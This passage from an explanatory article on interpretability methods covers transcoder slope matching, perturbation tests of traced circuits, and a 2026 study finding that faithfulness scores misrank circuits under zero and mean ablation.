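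With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also partly get around the penalty by using features with large weights that are barely active, which change the slopes but add little to the sparsity penalty. Researchers also shouldn't aim for a perfect match in a real model. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, some of the layer's slopes are side effects of that sharing, and Olah does not want the transcoder to copy them.

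Matching slopes still compares inputs and outputs, but it is a stricter test than matching outputs alone because it covers how the output would change if the input changed. In a single layer, far fewer substitutes with a different mechanism can pass it.

### Perturbing the original model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses transcoders at a larger scale. It replaces a language model's MLP layers with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, then traces how the active features lead to an answer on a particular prompt. It also adds correction terms for the transcoders' errors on each prompt. These terms guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the traced steps are right.

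Researchers therefore test the traced graph's steps on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a feature by changing the model's internal signals, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, if the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas has a "Texas" feature that leads to "Austin", suppressing "Texas" in the original model should make "Austin" less likely.

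A test like this could expose the memorized feature in Olah's example. Lowering the first number should reduce all three outputs in the transcoder, but only the first output in the original layer. However, a successful prediction supports only the steps involving features that researchers chose to perturb, not the whole graph, and a large perturbation may push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

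### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit also puts the model in an unusual state, because the circuit's components receive altered inputs even though the components themselves are unchanged. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit may score well because it works well with those altered inputs rather than because it is closer to the model's mechanism.

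In this October 2026 study, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score F, the negative KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better. On separate prompts they calculated Q, which for most tasks is the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's when everything outside the circuit has values from other prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

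They began with known circuits for IOI, year comparison (Greater-Than), docstrings and acronyms. They made alternative circuits of equal size by swapping some of a circuit's parts for parts outside it, so that no search method could be the cause of any errors. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. The circuits that F wrongly preferred under zero ablation were worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

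They then compared circuits from four search methods on the same four tasks. Edge-SP, the only method not yet described, learns through training which edges to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in Q for those pairs in parentheses.

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
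| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Under resample ablation, the rates ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the losses were small. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were close to a tie. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities gave similar rates.

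We should expect some disagreement between F and Q because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of about 0.002 but the wrong answer, while the second has a divergence of about 0.77 and the right answer. On this prompt, F ranks the first circuit higher and Q ranks the second higher, and it is far from obvious that Q's ranking is better.

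To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model and recalculated F. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first, and the change held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

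The result shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence of how often they are the main cause, because the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. A useful comparison would be how often the same search reverses rankings that were right to begin with.

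A more basic limit is that Q, like F, scores outputs under ablation. It depends on replacement values from other prompts, so it is subject to the same distortion. For Greater-Than, Q counts an answer as correct if the predicted year is later than the starting year, without comparing the circuit with the model. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% is therefore a conflict between KL divergence and getting the year right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and that they have shown a failure only relative to behaviour.

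Their tests on InterpBench are more direct evidence about the mechanism, because the correct circuit in those models is known. In one of the ten models, F under zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were worse by an average of 61 points. Under resample ablation, it misranked 1.1% of the same comparisons, with an average loss of 0.07 points. In the other nine models, F under resample ablation misranked at most 9.3% of comparisons, with an average loss of at most 0.34 points. Ranking a badly damaged circuit above the correct one is a failure to identify the mechanism by any standard, and in these models it was mainly a risk with zero ablation and, to a lesser extent, mean ablation.
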